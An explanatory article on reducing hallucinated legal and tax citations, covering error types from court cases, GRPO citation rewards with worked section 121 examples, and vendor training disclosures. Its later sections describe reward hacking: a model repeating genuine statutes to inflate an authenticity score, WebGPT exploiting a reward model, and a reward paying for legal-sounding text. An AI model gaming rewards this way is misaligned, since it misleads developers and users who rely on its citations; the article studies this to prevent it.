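# Citation and grounding rewards for reducing hallucination in legal and tax reasoning models

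## What counts as a hallucination in law and tax

Citation and grounding rewards are scores that developers use when they train language models to answer legal and tax questions. A citation reward scores which authorities an answer cites. An authority is any source of law that a lawyer can cite, such as a section of a statute or a court decision. A grounding reward scores whether the text of those sources supports what the answer states. Both aim to reduce hallucination. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and it can produce a fictitious court decision as fluently as a real one. A hallucination is a statement about law that is false, or that claims to rest on a source that does not exist or does not support it. These are different faults, and a check that catches one can miss another.

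*Harber v HMRC*, decided by the UK's First-tier Tribunal in 2023, is an early example from tax. *AI at the tax tribunal* (Cattell, 2026) recounts that Felicity Harber was appealing against a penalty for failing to notify HMRC, the UK tax authority, of her liability to capital gains tax when she disposed of a property. She argued that she had a reasonable excuse, and gave the tribunal the names, dates and summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won on that ground. The tribunal searched its own published decisions and other legal websites, but neither it nor HMRC could find any of the cases. Mrs Harber said that a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them, and accepted that an AI system might have produced them. The tribunal concluded that an AI system had produced them, accepted that she had not known this, and dismissed her appeal.

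Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC* describes another tax appeal, in which Marc Gunnarsson relied on three fictitious tribunal decisions to resist HMRC's demand that he repay £12,918 of coronavirus support payments. HMRC spotted the fictitious decisions in an outline argument that he filed the day before the hearing.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a minister or agency makes under a power in a statute. A holding is a court's ruling on the legal point that settles a dispute. It serves as precedent when later courts must follow it or at least take it into account. The weight of a precedent depends on the court. Upper Tribunal decisions bind later tribunals, but decisions of the First-tier Tribunal below it do not, so Mrs Harber's nine decisions would have been only persuasive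 even if they had been genuine.

American lawyers identify a reported case by volume, series and page. For example, "15 F.3d 1338" refers to *Cinel v. Connick*, which begins on page 1338 of volume 15 of the Federal Reporter, third series. A second page number, called a pincite, marks the cited passage.

Tax adds its own difficulties. Suppose a UK taxpayer who already pays income tax at the higher rate makes a gain of £20,000 on shares in the tax year 2025–26. The Taxation of Chargeable Gains Act 1992 imposes the tax, but the rate depends on how much of her income tax band she has used, which has to be worked out under the Income Tax Act 2007. Section 1K of the 1992 Act exempts a fixed amount of gains each year, which Parliament has cut from £12,300 for 2022–23 to £6,000 for 2023–24 and £3,000 since then. The model must also calculate the tax, which is 24% of £17,000 (£20,000 less £3,000),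 or £4,080. A model that used the £6,000 exemption would arrive at £3,360, even if it cited the right statute and section and made no arithmetic error.

### Six kinds of error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the citation errors in American court filings into five categories, each with an example that a court or an opponent had caught. Their categories cover only citations, but an answer to a legal question can also use the law incorrectly. The classification below merges some of their categories and adds the errors that matter most in tax.

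The crudest error is citing an authority that does not exist. A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real case. Statutes can be fictitious too. Charlotin records that a Canadian tribunal declined to consider fraud claims under a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" because there is no such Act.

A fabricated citation is slightly harder to spot when it attaches an invented name to a real reference number. In an Australian case about goods and services tax, Alexander Smith cited *Re Jowett v Commissioner of Taxation* [2011] AATA 433. Lawyers Weekly reported that the number was real but belonged to a different case, which contained nothing about the point he wanted to prove. A program that looked up only the number would have accepted the citation, so an existence check has to match the name and number together.

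A check for fabricated citations has to consult a record outside the model, because the model can also fabricate the opinions it cites. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions. When challenged, they submitted what purported to be copies of the opinions. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, ChatGPT had generated those as well, and they contained further bogus citations.

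False quotations are another form of hallucination. In May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of Louisiana found seven quotations in one brief that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them, as reported in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A law clerk had already caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the brief, to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. A quotation can be false even if it keeps the court's meaning. One test item built by Liu and colleagues says a dispute "resides within" certain exclusions, where the court had written "falls within those carve-outs".

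A misgrounded citation points to a real authority that does not support the claim attached to it. A lawyer in Pennsylvania wrote that the state's Superior Court, in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, had stressed that a plaintiff must prove the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The case exists, but Liu and colleagues report that it contains nothing on that point. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a misused case passes a check in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, which shows how later courts have treated a case, and that it may also survive a quick skim if it concerns a neighbouring area of law. A wrong pincite is a milder error, in which the citation names the right case but a page that does not contain the passage.

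Another kind of hallucination relies on outdated law, where the source is real and once supported the claim. Charlotin's database has an "Outdated Advice" heading that includes overturned case law, and it lists *Tolbert v. State*, a Georgia appeal from January 2026, partly under that heading. In tax, a source can become outdated when a new tax year begins, even without a court ruling, as with the £6,000 exemption.

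Misapplication of real law is harder to identify because every sentence about the source may be true. A model can accurately state the test for running an "enterprise", cite the right section, and still wrongly conclude that the facts meet the test. The central question in Smith's dispute was whether breeding French bulldogs was an enterprise, and the tribunal found that he had misunderstood and misapplied even the genuine authorities he cited.

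The last kind is a wrong calculation, such as giving 24% of £17,000 as £4,800 instead of £4,080. It belongs on the list because tax answers are often figures, and a reader who sees the right section cited beside a wrong figure has little reason to suspect the figure.

### A correct answer and a grounded one

Judge Edwards fined the Louisiana lawyer $1,000 and still granted part of his motion. Damien Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who file hallucinated material sometimes win because they are right on the merits. An answer can therefore be correct even when its citations are worthless, and anyone measuring hallucination must decide how to count such an answer.

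Varun Magesh and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), dealt with this by scoring each answer twice. On correctness, an answer is correct, incorrect or a refusal. On grounding, it is grounded if its key propositions carry valid references to relevant legal documents, misgrounded if they carry citations that do not support them, and ungrounded if they carry none. Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, accurate if it is both correct and grounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or lacks citations. Applied to the question of how much gain is exempt in 2025–26, the scheme works out like this:

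| Answer | Correctness | Grounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000, citing section 1K as now in force | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| £3,000, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| £3,000, citing a section on company losses | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| £6,000, citing section 1K as it stood in 2023–24 | Incorrect | The old text supports it | Hallucinated |
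| A statement that the sources do not settle the question | Refusal | None needed | Incomplete |

The third answer counts as a hallucination even though its figure is right, because a lawyer can only tell a sound answer from a lucky one by following the citation, and this citation does not lead to any support for the figure. The £6,000 answer is harder to handle in training, since a grounding reward that checks it against an old copy of the section will give it the full score.

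Magesh and colleagues used the scheme to test commercial products that rely on retrieval, which means searching a collection of legal texts and adding the results to the model's prompt so that it need not depend on what it learned in training. They put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and to GPT-4 without retrieval for comparison. Some questions were ordinary legal research. Others depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, asked for a simple fact about a case, or contained a false premise, such as a request to explain a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had joined the majority.

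Every product hallucinated. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each did so on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI left more than 60% of the questions incompletely answered, whereas Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Tools with the same hallucination rate can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. This matters when training a model on the hallucination rate alone, because the model can lower the rate either by answering correctly or by not answering. Magesh and colleagues found several causes of hallucination. Searches returned the wrong documents, the tools relied on authorities that were from the wrong jurisdiction or had been overruled, and answers went along with the user's mistake. The tools also misread text they had retrieved, so supplying real sources does not ensure that a model uses them properly.

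These figures describe products as they stood in 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17% to 33% as the rate at which retrieval-based legal research systems hallucinate, without mentioning how old the tested versions are. Later tests are fewer and measure different things. In 2025, Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on legal research, and all four scored above a baseline of practising lawyers. ChatGPT roughly matched the specialist products on accuracy but scored lower on the quality of its sources. The test did not cover the Lexis and Westlaw tools, so it does not show how much those have improved.

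Court records suggest that the problem persists. According to Vaquill (2026), a seller of legal data, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, admitted to using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin compared vendors' past and present marketing, and that most of them overclaimed about hallucination and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

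### What the court database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was on hallucinations in law. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. Many entries record only a warning, with no punishment.

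Fabricated citations are the most common error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors documented in such cases and classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives rougher figures, drawn from the database when it held about 1,800 cases, of a little over 30 for outdated advice and a little over 15 for repealed laws. Both breakdowns are second-hand, but they rank the types of error in the same order.

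Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 cases from the United States. Most of them, 885, involved a litigant without a lawyer, and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers list the tool at fault. About 57 of those list ChatGPT or another GPT model, and some 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers.

In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit called the problem one "that is getting worse—not better" (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The quarterly counts have since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. That may be right, though Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models do not invent citations at a consistently lower rate than older ones. Cases from recent quarters are also still being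 added, which could explain at least part of the fall. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and the November count, but only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter. If the two figures are from the same date, at least 33 of the additions must be decisions from earlier quarters.

This count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI. The count is also incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives the likely reasons: many hallucinations go unspotted, judges do not mention all the ones they spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings never reach the commercial databases. Charlotin does not think that there are "that many cases, all things considered". The count is consistent with his view, but also with the problem being much worse.

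The breakdown by kind is probably also skewed toward errors that are easy to find. A clerk who searches for a fabricated citation gets no result and knows at once that something is wrong. Someone has to read the case to catch a misgrounded citation, and think about the law to catch its misapplication. The 53% share for fabrications therefore partly reflects how easy they are to find, and the true share of subtler errors is likely higher. The Fifth Circuit has noticed a shift toward such errors. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

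A developer designing a reward faces the same range of difficulty, from checks that need only a quick lookup to those that need a specialist's judgment. Catching bad arithmetic and misapplied law requires checking the reasoning itself. For citations and the claims attached to them, the reward can depend on four things: whether the authority exists; whether it is relevant, meaning that it governs the question in the right jurisdiction and for the right year; whether its text supports the claim; and whether the model should have answered at all. The fourth check is needed because scoring that gives no credit for declining to answer encourages guessing.

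## How a citation reward changes what a model writes

A program that checks citations can flag a section that does not exist, but flagging it does not make the model less likely to invent another. Reinforcement learning uses the check to train the model. The model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developer needs only a score that a program can compute, not a perfect answer for the model to copy. For citations, the program can compare the sections an answer cites with an expert's list.

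Developers of several recent legal models have used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Any such method needs a baseline, because a score of 2 means little until one knows whether 2 is good for that question. An earlier method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, which learns to predict scores. GRPO does without that network and uses the average score of several answers to the same question. One round of training goes like this:

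1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. In *DeepSeekMath* the group had 64.
2. A checker, meaning whatever program or model does the scoring, gives each answer a score.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The software raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. It does this token by token, a token being a word or a piece of a word.

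The software has two ways to keep the model from changing too much in response to one round's scores. It limits how much the model can gain from changing any token's probability in a single update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

In standard GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer cites one right section and one wrong one and scores below average, training discourages both citations, along with every sound sentence around them. This tends to even out over many samples, because the wrong section appears mostly in low-scoring answers, while the right one also appears in high-scoring answers. Standard GRPO also averages over the length of each answer, so training discourages each token less in a long bad answer than in a short one. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant that scores each step of the reasoning separately.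 A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

### A worked example from section 121

Suppose a single homeowner asks how much of the gain from selling her home is exempt from US federal tax. Section 121(a) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts gain on a home that the seller has owned and lived in for at least two of the five years before the sale. Section 121(b) caps the exemption at $250,000, or $500,000 for many couples who file jointly. An expert would list both subsections as the expected authorities, and the developer puts them in the prompt with some other sections of the Code.

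The reward has three parts, with ranges taken from a study of Thai law, *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025). An answer earns up to 1 for following the required layout, which lets the program find its citations. It earns 0.5 if it cites nothing outside the supplied texts, and up to 1 for citation F1. Each part counts only if the answer passes the one before.

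Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the cited authorities that are on the expert's list) and recall (the share of the list that the answer cites). If the list contains section 121(a) and one other authority, an answer that cites only section 121(a) has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67.

These four answers all give the correct figure of $250,000. One also cites section 1034, a relief for people who bought a replacement home. Congress repealed it in 1997, and it is not among the supplied texts.

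| What the answer cites | Format | Supplied texts only | Citation F1 | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121(a) and 121(b) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| 121(a) only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.17 | 0.76 |
| 121(a), 121(b) and 1034 | 1 | 0 | Not counted | 1 | −0.42 |
| 121(a) and 121(b), in the wrong layout | 0 | Not counted | Not counted | 0 | −1.43 |

The mean score is 1.42 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so the best answer's advantage is (2.5 − 1.42) ÷ 0.99, or 1.09. Training raises the probability of that answer and, a little less strongly, of the answer that leaves out section 121(b). It lowers the probability of the other two.

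Now suppose the model wrongly applies the limit for couples, writes that the homeowner can exempt $500,000, and cites sections 121(a) and 121(b) in the right layout. This answer also scores 2.5, because the reward doesn't depend on the dollar figure. If it replaces the badly laid-out answer in the group, it gets an advantage of 0.74, the same as the correct answer with the same citations. The correct answer that cites only section 121(a) gets 0.20, so training reinforces it less than the wrong answer.

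### When a group produces no learning

If every answer in a group gets the same score, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then does nothing to improve the model's citations, whether the answers were all perfect or all useless. Developers therefore need questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

A model that has never cited the right section will not learn to from this reward, because there is no correct citation to reinforce. Even a model that occasionally cites it correctly may need large groups of attempts. If it cites both subsections correctly in 1% of its attempts, a group of four contains such an answer about 4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. Partial credit helps because an answer with one correct subsection can score higher than an answer with none, even before the model has found both.

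Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, encountered this problem with LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model. Even with examples in its prompt, it attached citations to very few of its sentences. They trained it to imitate cited answers written by ChatGPT before applying their rewards. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, likewise trained their Chinese legal model to imitate about 17,000 worked examples before using GRPO.

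An advantage measures how an answer compares with the others in its group, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a small difference in score when it is the only one. Suppose three answers cite both subsections and one leaves out section 121(b). The scores are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.17, and the weakest answer gets an advantage of −1.73. That is a harsher penalty than the badly laid-out answer received in the table, although the fault is much smaller.

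### Gated and summed rewards

The reward in the example is gated, meaning that failing one part cancels the parts after it. A developer could instead add up all three parts even when one fails. The answer that cites section 1034 would then score 1.8, because its F1 is 0.8, and the badly laid-out answer would score 1.5 if the program could still read its citations. The change hardly matters in this group, because the order stays the same and dividing by the standard deviation restores most of the spread. The advantages become 1.35, 0.46, −0.51 and −1.31.

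The choice between gating and addition matters more for an answer that cites only one section, an irrelevant one from the supplied texts. That answer scores 1.5 under either scheme. An answer that cites both right subsections and section 1034 scores 1 with gates and 1.8 with addition, so only gating ranks it below the irrelevant citation. Gating therefore pushes a model to stay within the supplied texts even if it picks the wrong one. A good argument for this in law is that one invented authority can get a whole filing thrown out. The drawback is slower learning at the start. If every answer in a group strays outside the supplied texts, they all get the same score, and training doesn't favor two right citations over none.

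When a reward sums several parts, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, and the weights determine how much. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) weights format at 1, correctness at 1 and grounding at 2. The grounding score is a classifier's estimate of whether the evidence supports the model's reasoning, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). With these weights, a well-formatted wrong answer with fully supported reasoning scores 3, the same as a well-formatted correct answer whose reasoning the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

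Cai and colleagues avoid this by giving 0.9 for choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question, 0.1 for format, and 0, 0.1 or 0.2 for the soundness of the legal reasoning. A wrong option can then earn at most 0.3. But a right option with the worst reasoning still earns 1.0 out of a maximum of 1.2, so the model has only a weak incentive to get the law right in its reasoning.

### Imitation, filtering and the first citation rewards

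The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. It is simpler, and it works even if the model has never cited anything. But somebody has to write or collect the examples, and the training gives the digits of a section number no more weight than any other token. The training also uses only good answers, so it doesn't directly penalize the mistakes the model tends to make.

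Filtering is an intermediate option. A developer can have the model write many answers, score them, and show the user only the best one, which requires no further training but multiplies the computation needed for each question. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune the model on the best answers. *DeepSeekMath* reports that fine-tuning worked significantly better when the answers came from the current model rather than the initial one, with most of the gain appearing late in training. GRPO also trains on answers from the current model, but it makes bad answers less likely as well as good answers more likely, in proportion to how far each answer's score is from the average.

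Early experiments on citing sources did not clearly favour reinforcement learning. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and had it collect quotations from web pages to support its answers. They trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a reward model that predicts these preferences. Judges preferred the version with reinforcement learning to the imitation-only version 58% of the time. Generating 64 answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest did better, at 68%, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, and that reinforcement learning had made its answers less varied, leaving less to choose from.

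Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built a similar system at DeepMind called GopherCite. It had to give a word-for-word quotation with each answer, and the software could block any quotation that did not match the source exactly. Such a block would stop the false quotations that have embarrassed lawyers, though not a genuine quotation that proves nothing. Human raters judged whether each answer was both plausible and supported by its quotation:

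| Method | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Reinforcement learning added about ten points when the model had only one attempt. Generating many answers and choosing among them added more. The margins of error are six to eight points, so it is unclear which training method is better when the system can choose among answers.

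These results seem to favor filtering, but a legal product could not filter by the score in the section 121 example. Calculating citation F1 requires an expert's list of the right authorities, and nobody has such a list for a question a client has just asked. A live filter can check whether a citation exists or came from the supplied texts, or it could use a reward model, as WebGPT and GopherCite did. A developer can use the expert's list directly only in training or testing.

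Huang and colleagues replaced the human ratings with automatic checks and made the rewards more local. Each sentence earned 0.2 if a classifier judged that the cited passages supported it and lost 0.2 if not. Each citation earned or lost the same amount depending on whether it helped support its sentence, and so did each key fact depending on whether the answer included it. They attached sentence scores to the end of the sentence, citation scores to the end of the citation and key-fact scores to the end of the answer, and used PPO rather than GRPO. This did better than a single score for the whole answer on almost every measure, although the gap was narrower for reinforcement learning than for filtering followed by fine-tuning, and one measure of citation quality was about the same. Filtering was again the stronger method on its own, and combining the two worked best. None of the questions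 were legal, so the results are only suggestive for law, but they do indicate that giving every token the same credit wastes some of the information in a citation check.

The two older papers also found that models can support false answers with citations, a problem that better credit assignment would not fix. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly represent the evidence. When asked whether making a wish leads to success, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite's answers to a set of questions built around common misconceptions were rarely true, despite high ratings for support. Most false beliefs have a document that supports them, and although a collection limited to statutes and judgments should contain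 less nonsense than the web, it still contains dissents, overruled cases and repealed sections.

### What legal and tax vendors have disclosed

The most detailed disclosure is *Training Frontier Review Table Models With Applied Compute*, from Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Harvey's Review Table answers a fixed set of questions about each of up to 10,000 uploaded documents, with citations to the text. It cites contracts, filings and emails rather than law, but the reward would work the same way for citations to legal authorities.

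It starts with a base score, which is the lower of the scores for correctness and for following the required format. A wrong answer gets zero whatever it cites. Citation quality is recall multiplied by precision, and it controls 30% of the final score:

final score = base score × (0.7 + 0.3 × recall × precision)

On the section 121 question, the correct answer would score 1 if it cited both subsections and 0.85 if it cited only section 121(a), while the $500,000 answer would score 0. This fixes the fault in the citation-only reward but requires a reference answer for every question. A correct figure with an irrelevant citation would still score 0.7, although Magesh and colleagues would count that answer as a hallucination.

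Harvey chose to multiply recall by precision because the product penalises excessive citation more heavily than F1 does. An answer that cites both relevant passages and eight irrelevant ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2. Its F1 is 0.33, but the product is 0.2. Citations that point to nothing also lower precision.

Harvey reports that the trained model reached 84.1% citation precision and 91.93% recall. Its citation score was 15.38 percentage points higher than that of GLM 5.2, the open model it started from. On Harvey's combined measure of answers and citations, it scored 0.903, compared with 0.867 for Claude Fable 5. Harvey ran these tests on its own benchmark, which measures much the same things as the reward, so one would expect a model trained on that reward to do well on it. Other AI models generated the training questions and reference answers, and human experts checked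 them.

Harvey has also trained models for longer pieces of legal work. It says it trained one of them, Tenet, by applying reinforcement learning to the open model Kimi K3, grading it on whether it produced substantive legal work efficiently. Fireworks, its partner on that project, said a detailed account of the reward design would follow. In a post about an earlier legal agent, Harvey stresses that the training works only if the scoring is reliable.

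Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has described a model aimed at law, tax and journalism. *Thomson* describes rewards designed to encourage faithful use of sources and accurate citation, which Chen, Parker and colleagues call vital to reducing hallucinations in high-stakes work. The larger Thomson model scored 87.9% on tax questions, up from 85.1% for Qwen3.5-397B, the open model it started from. The average score on the legal tests rose from 73.3% to 78.4%, but the general factuality score fell from 76.2% to 73.7%. These comparisons cover the whole training process, including new data and several other stages, so they do not show how much the citation rewards contributed to the gains or the decline.

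## Rewarding citations that exist

Of all the checks a citation reward can use, existence is the easiest to automate, because most of the work is looking things up. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a ChatGPT model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a decision at that volume and page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A checker would catch the error like this:

1. **Extract.** A pattern-matching program or a language model finds the citation and splits it into the case name, the volume (995), the reporter (F.2d, the Federal Reporter's second series), the first page (348) and any quotation.
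2. **Normalise.** The program rewrites each part in a standard form, so that "26 U.S.C. § 121(a)" and "section 121(a) of the Internal Revenue Code" count as one authority.
3. **Look up.** It searches a database for the reference number.
4. **Compare.** It compares the name, the number and any quoted words with the database record. Here the number is real but the name is wrong, so the citation fails.

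The third step depends on how complete the database is. Governments publish their statutes in full, so a developer can assemble a complete collection, and a section missing from it is probably fictitious. A complete collection of American case law is harder to assemble. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has gaps, and 132 of the genuine citations in Liu and colleagues' test produced no result there. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinations. GPT-5 flagged only 25.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere, which let it confirm 40 of the citations. It left 33 undecided.

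A reward that treated every failed lookup as a fabrication would therefore teach a model to avoid obscure cases, including the ones that decide the question. A safer reward would give no credit when a lookup fails and penalize a citation only when the record contradicts it, as with 995 F.2d 348. Page numbers are also hard to check, because about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong pincites.

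Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked citations against the legal texts supplied in the prompt. This method needs no database, but it works only when the developer supplies the law, and it counts a citation to a real section outside the prompt as an error.

### A score for genuine statutes

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, built an existence reward for Chinese statutes, which the model has to cite from memory. They adapted it from a measure in Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*. For each citation in the model's reasoning, the checker extracts the name of the law, the article number and the text that the model attributes to it. It then searches by meaning instead of by number: a small language model compares the attributed text with every provision in a database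 and picks the closest. The citation counts as genuine if it passes three tests. The article number must match, the name must be the law's official name or an accepted alias, and the attributed text must appear word for word in the official version. The reward is a simple proportion:

authenticity score = genuine citations ÷ all citations

An answer with no citations scores 0.

Searching by meaning finds the provision the model was probably citing, even if the number is wrong. But the word-for-word test fails even an accurate paraphrase, which may be one reason for the low scores when Hu and colleagues tested models in 2025. GPT-4o scored 16.0%, and GLM4-Chat-9B, a small open model, scored 6.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised GLM4's score to 26.9%, and three rounds of preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another, raised it to 38.4%. The favoured answer came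 from a prepared set with correct statutes, and the rejected one was the model's own. Before each round, Hu and colleagues dropped the questions that the model could already answer without a false statute and in wording close to the prepared answer, so that training concentrated on the hard ones. The automatic verdict matched the majority view of three lawyers on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

The 2025 version instructed the extracting model to ignore any citation that gave a name and number without the text of the law. This gap matters more in a reward than in a test, because a model in training could recite one article it knew well, cite the doubtful ones by number only, and score 1.

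### Repeating the genuine ones

Hu and colleagues suspected that a model could also exploit the proportion itself. To test this, they took a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and trained it further in two ways. Both added the authenticity score to the main rewards for getting the legal task right. Ordinary GRPO kept the score on throughout, while the other version used a program to switch it off when it stopped helping. They tested the starting model and both further-trained versions on the same set of real Chinese cases. The last column below is estimated from their averages by multiplying the citations per answer by the share that were not genuine.

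| Model | Authenticity score | Score for applying the right statutes | Citations per answer | Mentions of each right statute | Estimated false citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 | 4.87 | 0.8 |
| Scheduled reward | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 | 1.48 | 1.0 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the authenticity score rose by 39 points, while the score for applying the right statutes barely changed. Repeating a genuine statute raises the first score but not the second, which is an F1 over the set of statutes cited. For example, an answer that cites one genuine statute and one false one has an authenticity score of 0.5. Citing the genuine statute nine times raises that to 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9, even though the false statute is still there. Citations per answer grew 3.9-fold and mentions of each right statute 4.0-fold,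 so nearly all the growth seems to have been repetition. This is reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its training score without getting better at the task.

Repetition raises the score only when an answer contains a false citation, since an answer without one already scores 1. But the reward encourages a model that can't identify its false citations to repeat itself in every answer.

Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to this dilution, which leaves the number of false citations unchanged. But their averages suggest that false citations also fell, from about 1.5 to 0.8 per answer. If the number had stayed at about 1.5 while total citations per answer grew to 12.46, the score would have reached about 0.88 instead of 0.934. On these figures, dilution explains most of the improvement, but the model may also have learned to invent fewer statutes.

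The estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages. If one answer has two citations, both false, and another has ten, all genuine, the average score is 0.5 and the average number of citations is 6. That gives an estimate of three false citations per answer, but the true figure is one. Answers with no citations also distort the estimate, because they score 0 without containing a false citation. Hu and colleagues do not report a direct count of false citations, which is the only way to tell how much of the gain was real.

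### Switching the reward off in time

Their remedy, Lifecycle-Aware Backtrackable Policy Optimization (LABPO), limits how long the formula applies but doesn't change it. The main rewards, for getting the legal task right, stay on throughout. Six auxiliary rewards are active one at a time: two for the layout of the output, then one each for citation format, formal style, authentic statutes, and statutes that support the conclusion. Every 100 training steps, the program scores the model on a separate set of legal tasks. If the best score so far has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four of these intervals, the program retires the current auxiliary reward, restores the best version of the model from the period when that reward was active, and moves on to the next reward.

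This works against repetition because the decision depends on legal performance. A model that raises its authenticity score by repeating itself makes no progress on the separate tasks, so the program soon withdraws the reward and discards the later training. In the experiment with authenticity as the only auxiliary reward, the scheduled version ended with 4.27 citations per answer and the highest score for applying the right statutes, 0.681. But it had slightly more false citations than the ordinary version on the rough estimate, though the ordinary version's repetitive answers would be tedious to check.

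On the whole benchmark, the full method scored 0.7786, against 0.7667 for fine-tuning alone. Without restoring the earlier model, it scored 0.7718. Leaving all six auxiliary rewards on throughout gave 0.7671, slightly below the 0.7684 from the main rewards alone. The differences are small, but they give little reason to think an authenticity reward helps if it stays on throughout training. The schedule can require up to 80% more training steps, and it needs a separate set of questions with known answers. The model can also still exploit the loophole while the reward is active.

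### Paying for the look of legal writing

An even cruder reward counts citations without checking them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on such a reward to see what would happen. The reward increased with the number of citations, the number of legal-sounding words and the length of the answer, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. They measured each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and limited it to three in either direction. The answer's correctness did not affect the reward.

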